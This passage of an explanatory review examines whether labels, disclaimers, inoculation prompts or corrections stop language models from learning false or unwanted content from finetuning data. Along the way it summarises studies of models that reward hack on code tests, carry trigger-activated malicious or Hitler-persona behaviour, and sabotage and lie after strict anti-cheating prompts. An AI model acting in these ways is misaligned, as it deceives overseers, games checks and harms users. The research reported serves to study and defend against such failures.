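B(target) is the strength of the behaviour in the training examples. B(instructed) is its strength in the original model when the model receives the instruction. The factor k is how much of what the model learns under the instruction carries over to normal use, with 1 meaning all of it. The formula assumes that training makes the model match the examples when the instruction is present.

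In an invented example, the behaviour scores 5 before training and 90 in the training examples, and k is 1. If the instruction alone raises the original model's score to 85, training raises normal behaviour by only 5 points, to 10. If the instruction has no effect on the original model, training raises normal behaviour by 85 points, to 90.

Wichers and colleagues tested the formula by finetuning GPT-4.1 mini on answers with chosen traits, such as brevity and playfulness. They had a model rate eight traits from 0 to 100. The factor k was consistently close to 1 and somewhat lower for large changes. The relationship was looser in more realistic settings, where they tried many instructions against cheating on programming tasks, flattery, abusive replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions that drew more of the bad behaviour from the original model generally protected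 better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the original model cheat, so its behaviour could not predict which would work.

If the formula also holds for factual claims, it explains the pretend experiment quite well. The instruction to pretend comes with the whole false account, so a model that follows it will answer 450°F even before finetuning, and training has little left to change. A notice that a document is false contains no such instruction. The original model still assigns "450" a low probability after the notice, and training raises that probability by changing the weights.

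The instruction has to describe the behaviour rather than give a general warning. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on code with hidden security flaws, which made the model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that mentioned the flawed code reduced these answers, but a very similar instruction of about the same length that mentioned code but not the flaws did not.

Neither group tested factual claims, however, and one result from Slocum and colleagues fits the formula badly. Their longer warning contained a summary of the false story. After that summary, the claim should be much less surprising to a model in the rest of the document, yet the longer warning worked no better than a single sentence against the plausible claims. The summary may have been the problem, because if the model also trained on its words, it had to learn the claim to predict them. This could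 also explain why the instruction to pretend worked less well at the top of documents than in chats, where developers usually exclude the system prompt from the loss.

A developer using such an instruction would have to test its exact wording. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on chats in which the assistant praised users for their correct solutions. This also taught the model to agree with incorrect solutions. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training examples reduced this habit, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Preliminary experiments also suggested that this effect can weaken as training continues, perhaps because the model stops interpreting the instruction as it did at first.

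An instruction can also keep a model from learning things the developer wants it to learn. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful kept it from learning not only the playfulness but also most of the empathy. The instruction had already made the original model more empathetic, which left less to learn. Similarly, a withdrawn bulletin may contain one wrong torque value and a page of sound advice about burners. Telling the model to pretend that the whole bulletin is true might keep it from learning the advice as well as the wrong value.

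### Reading "not" and learning from it

Warnings might also fail because models handle negation badly. Some models do, although this turns out to explain only a little about disclaimers.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what language models represent internally with what they answer. In one part of the study, Laubrock presented 748 pairs of negated statements to six base models, which had only been pretrained, and to their finetuned versions. One statement in each pair was true and the other false. For example, "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true because Bokaro is in India.

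Laubrock examined the internal states with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers inside a model. Training a probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" gives a direction in those numbers that separates true statements from false ones. In the base versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, this direction classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. It apparently represented whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not".

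The table gives d′ for these two models, a measure of how well something separates true from false statements. Zero is chance, a negative value means the order is reversed, and 4.54 is the highest possible value for this set.

| Model | Version | Answers | Probe trained on plain statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Base | 0.80 | −1.28 |
| OLMo 2 | Finetuned | 3.36 | 0.69 |
| Apertus | Base | −0.88 | −1.43 |
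| Apertus | Finetuned | 4.54 | 3.05 |

A second probe, trained on negated statements, perfectly separated the true ones from the false ones in both base models. The models therefore contained the information they needed, but their answers didn't use it until after finetuning. Laubrock also copied internal states from the finetuned OLMo 2 into its base version. Copying only the states for the words of the statement, at layer 12 of 32, carried over 82% of the improvement, so finetuning had changed how this model represents a negated statement. In Apertus, most of the change was in the states for the words after the statement.

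The base models that answered wrongly may have been following the general truth direction, but Laubrock did not check whether their answers matched it statement by statement. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged all the negated statements correctly.

More recent models can still answer a question as if the word "not" were absent. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then the negated version, "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in about 52%. People rarely ask such questions, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models handle "not" in ordinary sentences.

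Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of the "not" inside four open models. When negation succeeds, some components weaken the retrieval of "Madrid", others strengthen the general idea of a city, and others promote a default alternative such as "Paris". In Gemma 3 12B, removing the internal signal that starts this process restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Negation fails when the suppression is too weak to overcome the original answer. Models repeated that answer more often when they had been confident in it.

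In these models, then, the "not" in the prompt suppresses the link between Spain and Madrid for one answer but doesn't remove it. When a technician asks "What torque does the burner fitting need?", the question contains no "not". If finetuning has linked the fitting to 60, nothing in the question will suppress that figure, however well the model handles negation.

When a bulletin containing the sentence "The burner fitting does not take 60 newton metres" is in the prompt, the model can answer a question about the sentence by combining the "not" with the rest. Training on the sentence makes "60" more probable after "The burner fitting does not take". The model could learn that 60 is the wrong figure, but learning only an association between the fitting and the number lowers the loss just as well. The sentence also contains no other figure for the model to give instead.

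In the finetuning that repaired OLMo 2 and Apertus, by contrast, "not" could change the right answer. Laubrock searched the finetuning data of both models and found or estimated more than 2,000 requests in each to judge whether a statement was true. In these examples, the model has to predict the verdict. If adding "not" to the statement turns "True" into "False", a model that ignores the word incurs a higher loss. Laubrock considers the search result consistent with these examples having caused the repair, but not enough to establish it.

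The warnings from Slocum and colleagues cannot have failed mainly because the model misread them. Their Llama model had already been finetuned as an assistant, and it interpreted the warnings correctly when asked about them. Most of the warnings also used words like "false" and "fake" rather than a "not" inside the sentence that made the claim.

Sutradhar and Roger compared more directly what happens inside a model when a false claim is in its prompt and when it has been trained on one. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal states partway through the network into the words those states favour. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared while the model processed answers that relied on a false claim. In the original Qwen3-8B, these words appeared much more strongly when the claim was in the prompt than when the prompt was empty.

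The models finetuned on a single false claim showed the same internal reaction to other false claims, but not to the one they had trained on. For that claim, the count of words used to measure the reaction was no higher than when a model recalled true facts. The training documents carried no warnings, and counting words is an indirect way to measure what a model represents. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with a common spot check. If a finetuned model still rejects well-known falsehoods, that doesn't show it would reject the one in its training data.

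## Labels that training can teach a model to use

In those experiments with warnings, a model could ignore the warning without getting worse at predicting any other training text. If some of the training text depends on a label, the model can learn to use the label. Even a meaningless string of letters can then affect how much the model learns from the statement after it.

### Random strings as marks of reliability

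*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed this with aliases for famous people. The work dates from 2023, and the main model, Pythia, had only 2.8 billion weights. The researchers finetuned it on questions and answers about historical figures, replacing most names with random strings. Separate training examples, called definitions, linked each string to a person.

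Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Suppose the tags are "kwzjdu" and "ptrvqe". The definition "kwzjdu xyz Cleopatra" means that xyz is Cleopatra, and another training example answers the question of what xyz did with "Queen". The definition "ptrvqe abc Socrates" links abc to Socrates, but all the training answers about abc fit somebody else. Learning the first definition makes a model better at predicting the answers about xyz, while learning the second makes it worse at predicting the answers about abc. Unlike the heading on the withdrawn bulletins, the tags therefore help the model predict other training text.

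In a second stage, the researchers trained the same model on definitions of new strings, with the same two tags but no questions.

| Stage | Tag | Definition | Training answers about the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | Fit Cleopatra |
| First | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Fit somebody else |
| Second | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| Second | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

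They then asked the model about the new strings. If it had learned that qwe is Curie, it should answer that qwe was a scientist. Across 20 runs, the model's answers matched the definition more often when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The model had predicted both sets of definitions equally well during training, so the difference did not show up in the training loss. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

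The effect was small on questions like those in the training data and larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string. Even in the first stage, the unreliable tag didn't stop the model from partly learning the wrong definitions, and the model answered questions about those strings slightly worse than questions about strings with no definition.

On the direct question, the model did better with definitions under a third tag it had never seen than with those under the reliable tag. Perhaps the first stage had mainly taught it to discount the unreliable tag, which is the effect the oven company needs. But when the researchers combined the two stages into one, they found that the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one, and they could not explain why the results differed.

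The tags had no effect on learning when each came with right and wrong definitions equally often. When the tags were accurate 95% of the time, the model learned wrong definitions that had the reliable tag better than right definitions that had the unreliable one. Incomplete labels are therefore a risk in any archive. If unmarked bulletins are nearly always right, a model may learn especially well from the few that are wrong.

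Word order also mattered, and the tag had a clear effect only when the person's name came last, after both the tag and the string. When the name came before the string, the model performed very poorly on the direct questions and the tag made no difference. This is the same one-way learning that Lampinen and colleagues found with their invented celebrities. When the tag came at the end, it had no effect on direct questions and a weak effect on the others. A label at the top of a bulletin is therefore more promising than one at the bottom.

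The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights and grew with size, at least partly because larger models knew more about the people. The researchers also found it in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They tested no models near the size of current leading ones and used only artificial datasets.

To find out how the tags worked, the researchers compared the weight changes that different training examples would cause. The change from a definition with the reliable tag was closer in direction to the change that would improve answers about the same string than the change from a definition with the other tag was. They measured this before the model had trained on those definitions, so the first stage of training had already created the difference. In another test, a linear probe on the model's internal states while it was answering could not identify which tag a string's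 definition had carried. The tag therefore probably affects what the model stores in the first place, rather than being checked when the model answers. A model that had learned to discount withdrawn bulletins in this way might leave out the 60 without being able to tell a technician that the company had withdrawn it.

Ordinary words did not clearly work better as tags than random strings. In a side experiment, the researchers skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as tags. Direct questions about who a string stood for showed that the model had learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements, but questions about details such as where the person had lived did not show this.

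### Why credible experts made no difference

Slocum and colleagues cited this work when they tested whether models learn more from sources that look trustworthy. They had Claude rewrite their finished documents in four ways. The models' belief in the false claims did not change when Claude replaced the invented experts and institutions with famous real ones, replaced them with believable invented ones, or removed all signs of affiliation. Belief fell somewhat when Claude replaced technical terms with everyday language. The drop was larger when a model had to choose between full accounts of the true and false versions. But those accounts were highly technical themselves, and the rewritten documents were often more generic, so credibility may not explain the drop.

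The two findings are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on many answers that it could predict better by using the tags. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, every source made the same claim, whether it was a famous university or nobody in particular. Nothing in this training data linked credibility to accuracy, so any effect had to come from what the model had learned about sources in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues also never attributed a claim to a source with a bad reputation.

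The amount of text could also have hidden a modest effect. If a less credible source halved what the model learned from each document, training on 40,000 such documents would be roughly equivalent to training on 20,000 credible ones. Since 10,000 documents were already enough to produce high belief in the more plausible claims on direct questions, the difference might barely show in the tests.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from these studies. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post, uses the result with the tags to argue that models trained on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems may learn to treat them differently from real documents, and might even come to distrust the developers who made them up. One commenter replied that this evidence was out of date because Slocum and colleagues had found little or no effect of source reliability. The post's author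 answered that the amounts of data were too different to compare. One pretraining project used 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, while Slocum and colleagues used 20 million and Krasheninnikov and colleagues probably about 2 million.

The author is right that neither study shows what happens at 11 billion tokens. But scale alone doesn't explain why the tags worked and the credentials didn't, since only the tags came with evidence of their reliability. The commenter also suggested telling the model that the stories are synthetic, and doubted that this would make the training less effective. The failed disclaimers support that expectation, at least for plausible content, because models learned the false claims despite the warnings.

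Neither research group trained a model first on many labelled documents that other training text contradicts, and then on new documents with the same label. That experiment would help the oven company most.

### A tag that contains the claim

Sutradhar and Roger did teach a model to use a label on full documents, though they wanted it to believe the labelled claims. Their experiment, described earlier, used a special field in the prompt. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF and hope it can replace the separate finetuned models that ordinary SDF requires for each set of claims.

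In one training example, the field contained the claim that astronomers had found Jupiter's Great Red Spot gone in December 2026, and a nostalgic article about the lost storm followed. The researchers masked the loss on the field. The main training set had almost 500,000 documents covering 1,025 claims.

The researchers also put true claims in the field of some documents, because otherwise the model might have learned that the field signals falsehood. They included ordinary requests with the field missing, empty or filled with an irrelevant claim, and trained the model to answer these as it originally would have. The archive of withdrawn bulletins has no comparable examples to show a model how to answer when the label is absent.

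The belief rates of up to 0.86 given earlier are for claims the model had never trained on, so it had learned a general rule for using the field. Learning this rule seems to depend more on the number of different claims than on the number of documents about each. In a smaller experiment with 40 claims, increasing the documents per claim from 100 to 500 raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

These rates don't mean the model will believe anything in the field. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower for false claims from two public datasets. A model can also score higher just by no longer naming the prompt as its source. The researchers later rewarded the model directly for using claims without citing the field, and they warn that this may have taught it not to mention the source without making it believe the claims more firmly.

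For withdrawn documents, the model's belief in the claim when the field was absent depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Sutradhar and Roger tried three rates, each twice the one before. With the claim in the field, all three led to the same level of belief within 64 steps. With no field, belief stayed at the untrained model's level at the lowest rate but rose at both higher rates. So a model can train on documents that assert a false claim and still give its original answers when the label is missing. A company that tested only with the label in place could not tell whether its learning rate had kept the claim from spreading to unlabelled contexts.

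The field probably helps because, like the instruction to pretend, it states the claim and so leaves less for training to change. A model can't infer the number 60 from the heading "withdrawn".

A developer might therefore put the false figure in a masked heading, but this could fail if the heading also calls the figure false. Slocum and colleagues used a longer warning that summarised the false story, and it still did not protect models against plausible claims. However, they trained on 40,000 documents about a single claim, while Sutradhar and Roger used about 500 per claim. Neither team tested a masked "false" label with only 500 documents per claim.

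### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting, in which the training examples ask for the unwanted behaviour, applies a related idea to how models behave.

Tan and colleagues ran an experiment whose training data resembles an archive in which only some documents are bad. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. Without any instruction, the model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model reliably answered in French if that instruction was absent. It had learned from the French examples what to do without the instruction. The oven company's model could learn in the same way from current bulletins with the right figures.

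The instruction can be an invented code if the model has already learned what it means. Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob" and in capital letters after "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples kept the model from learning to use Spanish in general, about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" was less effective at keeping it from learning to use capitals in general. A made-up source tag might work the same way after suitable training, though these results suggest it would not work reliably.

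Developers don't always need to know which examples are bad. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 samples of insecure code with 6,000 samples of secure code and put a secret trigger phrase in the requests for the insecure ones. A model trained on this mixture gave malicious answers whenever the trigger appeared. They then added the same instruction to every example, telling the model to be malicious only if the request contained an unusual token. This largely prevented the trigger from working later, even though the instruction didn't identify the trigger or the bad examples. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

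Wichers and colleagues tested the method on reward hacking in code. They trained a small Qwen model on solutions that passed the one test shown in the task but didn't solve the general problem. To inoculate the model, they added an instruction to every training prompt, such as one to write code that would work only on that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the finetuned model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every training solution was a hack. It had apparently learned useful things, such as correct Python syntax, from the hacks. Irrelevant instructions, such as one to avoid C#, worked much worse.

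The researchers also added the instructions to data without the unwanted behaviour, as might happen if a company labelled whole folders. This did not significantly harm performance on the main tasks, but in one setting it made the model worse at following instructions in general. The method requires developers to know what behaviour to ask for, which is a serious limitation for a company that hasn't found all its bad bulletins.

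The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic study of models that learned to cheat on their training tasks. Strict prohibitions against cheating made the models more likely to sabotage and lie. Because blocking every way of cheating is technically difficult, Anthropic also tried training prompts that explicitly allowed cheating. The formula from Wichers and colleagues would predict that prohibitions backfire. If a prohibition makes cheating less likely at first, training has to change the model more to match examples of cheating. A notice that a statement is false may have a similar effect on a model that takes the notice seriously, because it makes the statement less expected.

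### How the behaviour can return

Inoculation may leave the unwanted behaviour in the model and merely tie it to certain prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this with data that leads GPT-4.1 to take on the identity of Adolf Hitler. The data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, and 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all included a request for the same unusual answer format, which the researchers used again in their tests.

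Without inoculation, the finetuned models gave Hitler as their name in 31% of answers. The researchers trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in every example. Without such an instruction at test time, nine of the ten almost never identified as Hitler, but they nearly always did when the prompt included the training instruction. Some also identified as Hitler after "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although the results varied greatly between models.

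If a "withdrawn" label worked the same way, it could fail on the questions where it matters most. A technician who asks "Was the torque for the burner fitting withdrawn?" uses the word that accompanied the false figure, 60, in training. The model might then be more likely to answer 60 than if the technician had just asked for the torque. A test of the label should therefore include questions that mention withdrawal, some of which ask for advice still in force.

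The wording of the instruction affects how easily this happens. Dubiński and colleagues also tried an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have. This instruction prevented the Hitler identity in every model, and the identity returned only with prompts very close to the original instruction. The researchers caution that two instructions are too few to establish a pattern.

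They also trained GPT-4.1 directly on false statements, using 6,000 confident but obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and an instruction asking for such answers. They then tested for emergent misalignment, which is when a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then acts badly in unrelated situations. They did not report whether the model gave wrong trivia answers without the instruction. With the training instruction back in the prompt, about 22% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the wrong trivia answers, and about 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, the model also gave no misaligned answers after similar instructions or ones with the opposite meaning. A model's own text is more predictable to it, which again leaves less for training to change. Old service bulletins are written by people, so this result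 may not apply to them.

Inoculation still reduced bad behaviour in ordinary use, and Dubiński and colleagues think it may be worthwhile for developers who know its limits. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that inoculation prevented emergent misalignment from reward hacking in their experiments, but they cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in other models.

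### Documents about how a model behaves

Developers can also try to change a model's behaviour by training it on descriptions of that behaviour. For a study of reward hacking, Hu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one describing a world in which Claude always reward hacks when it can and the other a world in which it never does. The "always" set had about 150 million tokens and the "never" set about 92 million. Each model trained on its set three times.

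The researchers then gave the models tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a highly positive phone review from a list of specifications. Another model judged whether each response was a hack, for instance because it exaggerated the phone's features. It also checked the tested model's reasoning for signs of trying to maximise its reward. The table shows the results for the largest model in an internal series and for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

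| Model and measure | Before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The "never" documents reduced reward hacking a little in both models but also made them reason more about reward. Hu and colleagues think the extra reasoning arose because some of these documents explained that following the user's wishes is the best way to maximise reward. The documents differed from disclaimers because they directly described what the developers wanted the model to do, whereas a withdrawn bulletin still contains the bad advice under its heading.

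The "always" documents did not increase hacking in one of the models, and the "never" documents did not reduce it in the smallest model, which often had difficulty staying on task. Further, more realistic training of the Haiku model removed nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behaviour, such as deception, though smaller effects sometimes remained.

*Consider keeping your threat models private*, an Effective Altruism Forum post replying to the study, argues that publishing descriptions of how AI might cause harm could make AI systems more likely to cause it. The study's results weakly support this worry. Hu and colleagues used huge numbers of documents about one subject and placed them all at the end of pretraining, which they acknowledge artificially strengthened the effect. Their "never" documents also discussed reward hacking at length, but reduced it in most of the models.

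Jose and Stastny asked whether training on documents could serve the same purpose as an inoculation prompt, by changing what a model learns from later training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well. The tasks were 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass by cheating but not by solving the problem as described.

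On questionnaires and in debates, the model consistently expressed the view the documents had taught. It also judged its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. An instruction in the training prompts that made the same point kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

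Asking a model about a label may not show whether the label will work in training. A finetuned model may correctly explain that withdrawn bulletins are unreliable and still learn their figures in the next round of training. The documents had even made one form of misbehaviour more common before the reinforcement learning began.

Jose and Stastny also used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views previously unconnected to it. Models that later learned to cheat did adopt those views. They conclude that training documents can create new associations that guide later learning, but do not easily replace old ones, such as the link between cheating and being a bad assistant. This would also fit the success of the random tags, which had no earlier associations to replace.

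## Corrected training data and the decisions built on it

A company that doesn't want to rely on labels can correct the text itself. The oven company could replace 60 with 16 in the withdrawn bulletin before finetuning. If it has already finetuned the model, it can train the model further on text with the right figure. Technicians may then ask the model for the torque, or ask a question that depends on it, such as which torque wrench to pack. After either correction, the model can get one of these questions right and the other wrong, so asking only for the torque is not a full check.

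Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, measured how much a model's direct answers can differ from its decisions. They trained models on false statements, tested their answers and decisions, and then tried to repair the models with true statements. Earlier studies of false training data mostly looked at answers. For example, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, define a model's belief as its preference between a true and a false continuation of a prompt.

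### False capitals and a matched control

The main experiment used statements like "The capital of France is Berlin". Each model trained on 1,000 false statements for every country whose capital the researchers changed. In the runs with the two smallest models, they changed 11 capitals and wrote all the statements from five sentence templates. The training data for these runs also kept 465 true statements about each of these countries. The false statements made up about 35% of the tokens, far more than in any ordinary archive.

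Further training changes a model even when the text is true, so for every model trained on false capitals, the researchers trained a second one on true capitals. Both started from the same weights and used the same random seed and the same documents in the same order, apart from the added statements about capitals. For the two smallest models, the researchers also trained another truthful version with a different seed. The two truthful versions disagreed on some decisions, which showed how much disagreement to expect by chance.

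A separate experiment shows why the comparison matters. Training a 9-billion-parameter model to say that Spain's capital is Beijing lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.39 points. The score of a matching model trained to say Madrid fell by almost as much. The 0.31-point difference was within noise, so nearly all of the loss came from the extra training rather than the false capital.

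### One board of Guess the Capital

To test decisions based on the model's answers, the researchers built a game called Guess the Capital. The finetuned model answers questions about a country's capital from memory. A simple program is given eight city cards and uses the answers to pick one. The program always follows the same rule, so it can pick a different card only if the model's answers change. The training data contained nothing about the game.

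Each of the program's seven questions is whether the capital is one of four named cities. This table shows an invented board for France.

| Question | Cities named | Answer if the capital is Paris | Answer if the capital is Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris, Rome, Oslo, Tokyo | Yes | No |
| 2 | Berlin, Rome, Cairo, Tokyo | No | Yes |
| 3 | Paris, Berlin, Oslo, Cairo | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Madrid, Oslo, Cairo, Tokyo | No | No |
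| 5 | Paris, Rome, Madrid, Cairo | Yes | No |
| 6 | Berlin, Rome, Madrid, Oslo | No | Yes |
| 7 | Paris, Berlin, Madrid, Tokyo | Yes | Yes |

The eighth card, Lima, appears in none of the questions, so seven "no" answers indicate Lima. Every card has its own pattern of answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. The program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers.

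Suppose the model answers as if the capital were Paris, except on question 1. The Paris pattern is one answer away and every other pattern is at least three away, so the program still picks Paris. If the model also gets question 2 wrong, Paris, Berlin and Cairo are each two answers away, and the program picks whichever of them best fits the strength of the answers. If the model gets question 5 wrong as well, the program picks Berlin. One wrong answer therefore doesn't change the result, but a model that wavers between Paris and Berlin can end up with Cairo.

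The model doesn't write its answers. The researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the words "true" and "false":

p = σ(½ · [ℓ(S) − ℓ(S′)])

Here S is the group of four cities in the question and S′ is the other four. ℓ(S) is the log probability of "true" minus that of "false" when the question names S. Subtracting ℓ(S′) cancels any general preference for one of the two words, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A value of at least ½ counts as "yes".

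The direct probe, which is simpler, checks whether the model gives a higher probability to Berlin or to Paris after five different openings, such as "The capital of France is".

### What eight models answered and what they chose

The table shows averages over five training runs per model. The first number in each pair is for truthful training and the second for false training.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct probe | False capital picked in game | True capital picked in game |
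|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
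| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

In the direct probe, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time, but in the game, training on the false claims raised the share of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B almost always preferred the false capital when completing a sentence, yet its answers in the game led to the true one on 96.1% of boards.

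The program's tolerance for errors explains part of this gap, but much of it appears before the program chooses. When the smallest model chose directly among eight candidate cities, it picked the false capital 94.5% of the time. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false side on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27 to 29% for the truthful versions. Judging whether a group of cities contains the capital is quite unlike completing the sentences in the training data, and the false claim apparently carried over only weakly.

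False training also caused other errors. In seven of the eight models, accuracy fell by more than the rise in answers matching the false capital. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its answers matching the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Some of these errors are consistent with a model using two capitals inconsistently, which leads the program to a third card. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions where the true and false capitals gave different answers, and rose slightly on the rest.

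Gemma's losses look different because, in a separate run with fewer false statements, its accuracy also fell from 89.3% to 70.2% on questions where the false capital made no difference to the answer. That suggests the training damaged its ability to answer such questions at all. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible cause. It reports that learning new facts makes models forget old ones, and more so when the two overlap. After a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made errors about real cities like Milan. Using a meaningless code in place of the invented name had no such effect.

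### Facts that pass the direct probe

After training on 500 false statements per country, each of the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital on the direct probe in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs). An auditor who relied on the probe would have cleared those 15 cases. But they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training switched the smallest model's pick from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 such boards for the second-smallest model. Between two truthfully trained models, the corresponding switches averaged 3 boards for the smallest model and 1.5 for the second-smallest.

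The probe missed this because it measures only which capital the model prefers. For the cases that passed in the smallest model, the per-token odds favoring the true capital had fallen from about 100 million to one down to about 1.2 to one. In that model, passing and failing facts changed decisions about equally often, though the estimates are rough because there were few countries.

A model can write the false capital even when the true one scores higher on the probe. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B asserted a false capital in 17 written answers, and in ten of them the true capital had the higher score. It never wrote the true capital when the false one had scored higher.

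Models not finetuned on false claims also respond differently to a direct question than to a task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, collected 300 false statements and found that models often corrected a statement shown on its own but not when it appeared in a routine task. Their tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so politeness to the user may explain part of the effect. Even so, a technician who asks for a tidy summary of an old bulletin gives the model this kind of task.

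### Why a model can state a fact without using it

By contrast, the models that Slocum and colleagues trained used a false baking temperature in code for an oven, probably because their training documents were far more varied than the capital statements, which came from a few templates.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between stating a fact and using it in small Qwen models. For example, they trained the models on the invented fact that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, then asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A strict score required the right conclusion, while a lenient one also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. After training on the same statement in two fixed formats, the lenient score was 26 to 28 points higher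 than the strict one. After training on 24 varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. Varied rewordings and questions helped the models use the fact even when none of them showed it in use, but more repetition did not consistently help.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, looked inside models for the cause. After finetuning on a person's new citizenship, models named the new country 97 to 100% of the time, but when asked in one step for the head of state of that person's country, they were right only about 30% of the time. To answer, a model has to work out the country internally and then look up its head of state, and it starts reading the country in its middle layers. Finetuning had barely changed what those layers represented and had mainly trained the model to output the new country's name. In one of the models, Shi inserted the model's own representation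 of the new country at the right layer, and accuracy rose from between 21 and 28% to about 54% without further training.

A torque value learned from one or two bulletins could behave the same way. The model might state 60 when asked but choose a wrench as though it had never trained on the bulletin. A false figure would then leave some of the model's decisions unaffected, but correcting the figure would not change those decisions either. Nobody has yet applied Shi's measurements to models trained on false claims that carry a warning.

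Writing out reasoning may remove this protection. Tian and Rizoiu asked their models for the currency used in a country's capital, either directly or after naming the capital. Asked directly about Chile, one model answered with the Chilean peso. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Across 231 such questions to three versions of this model, it gave the false city's currency, continent or language 63 times when it named the capital first and once when it answered directly. Only four questions met all the researchers' conditions for a clean test, all in one version of the model, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. The effect is worth testing on current assistants, many of which write out intermediate steps before answering.

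Most of the models in the capital experiments were small, and the largest, Kimi-Linear, uses only 3 billion of its 48 billion weights at a time. Larger models may combine trained facts better, but size alone does not solve the problem. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off. They correctly combined two facts from memory only 37 to 64% of the time, although they could recall each fact separately. When the facts were in the prompt, they were right at least 94% of the time, even when they had to combine three.

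### The bushfire posts

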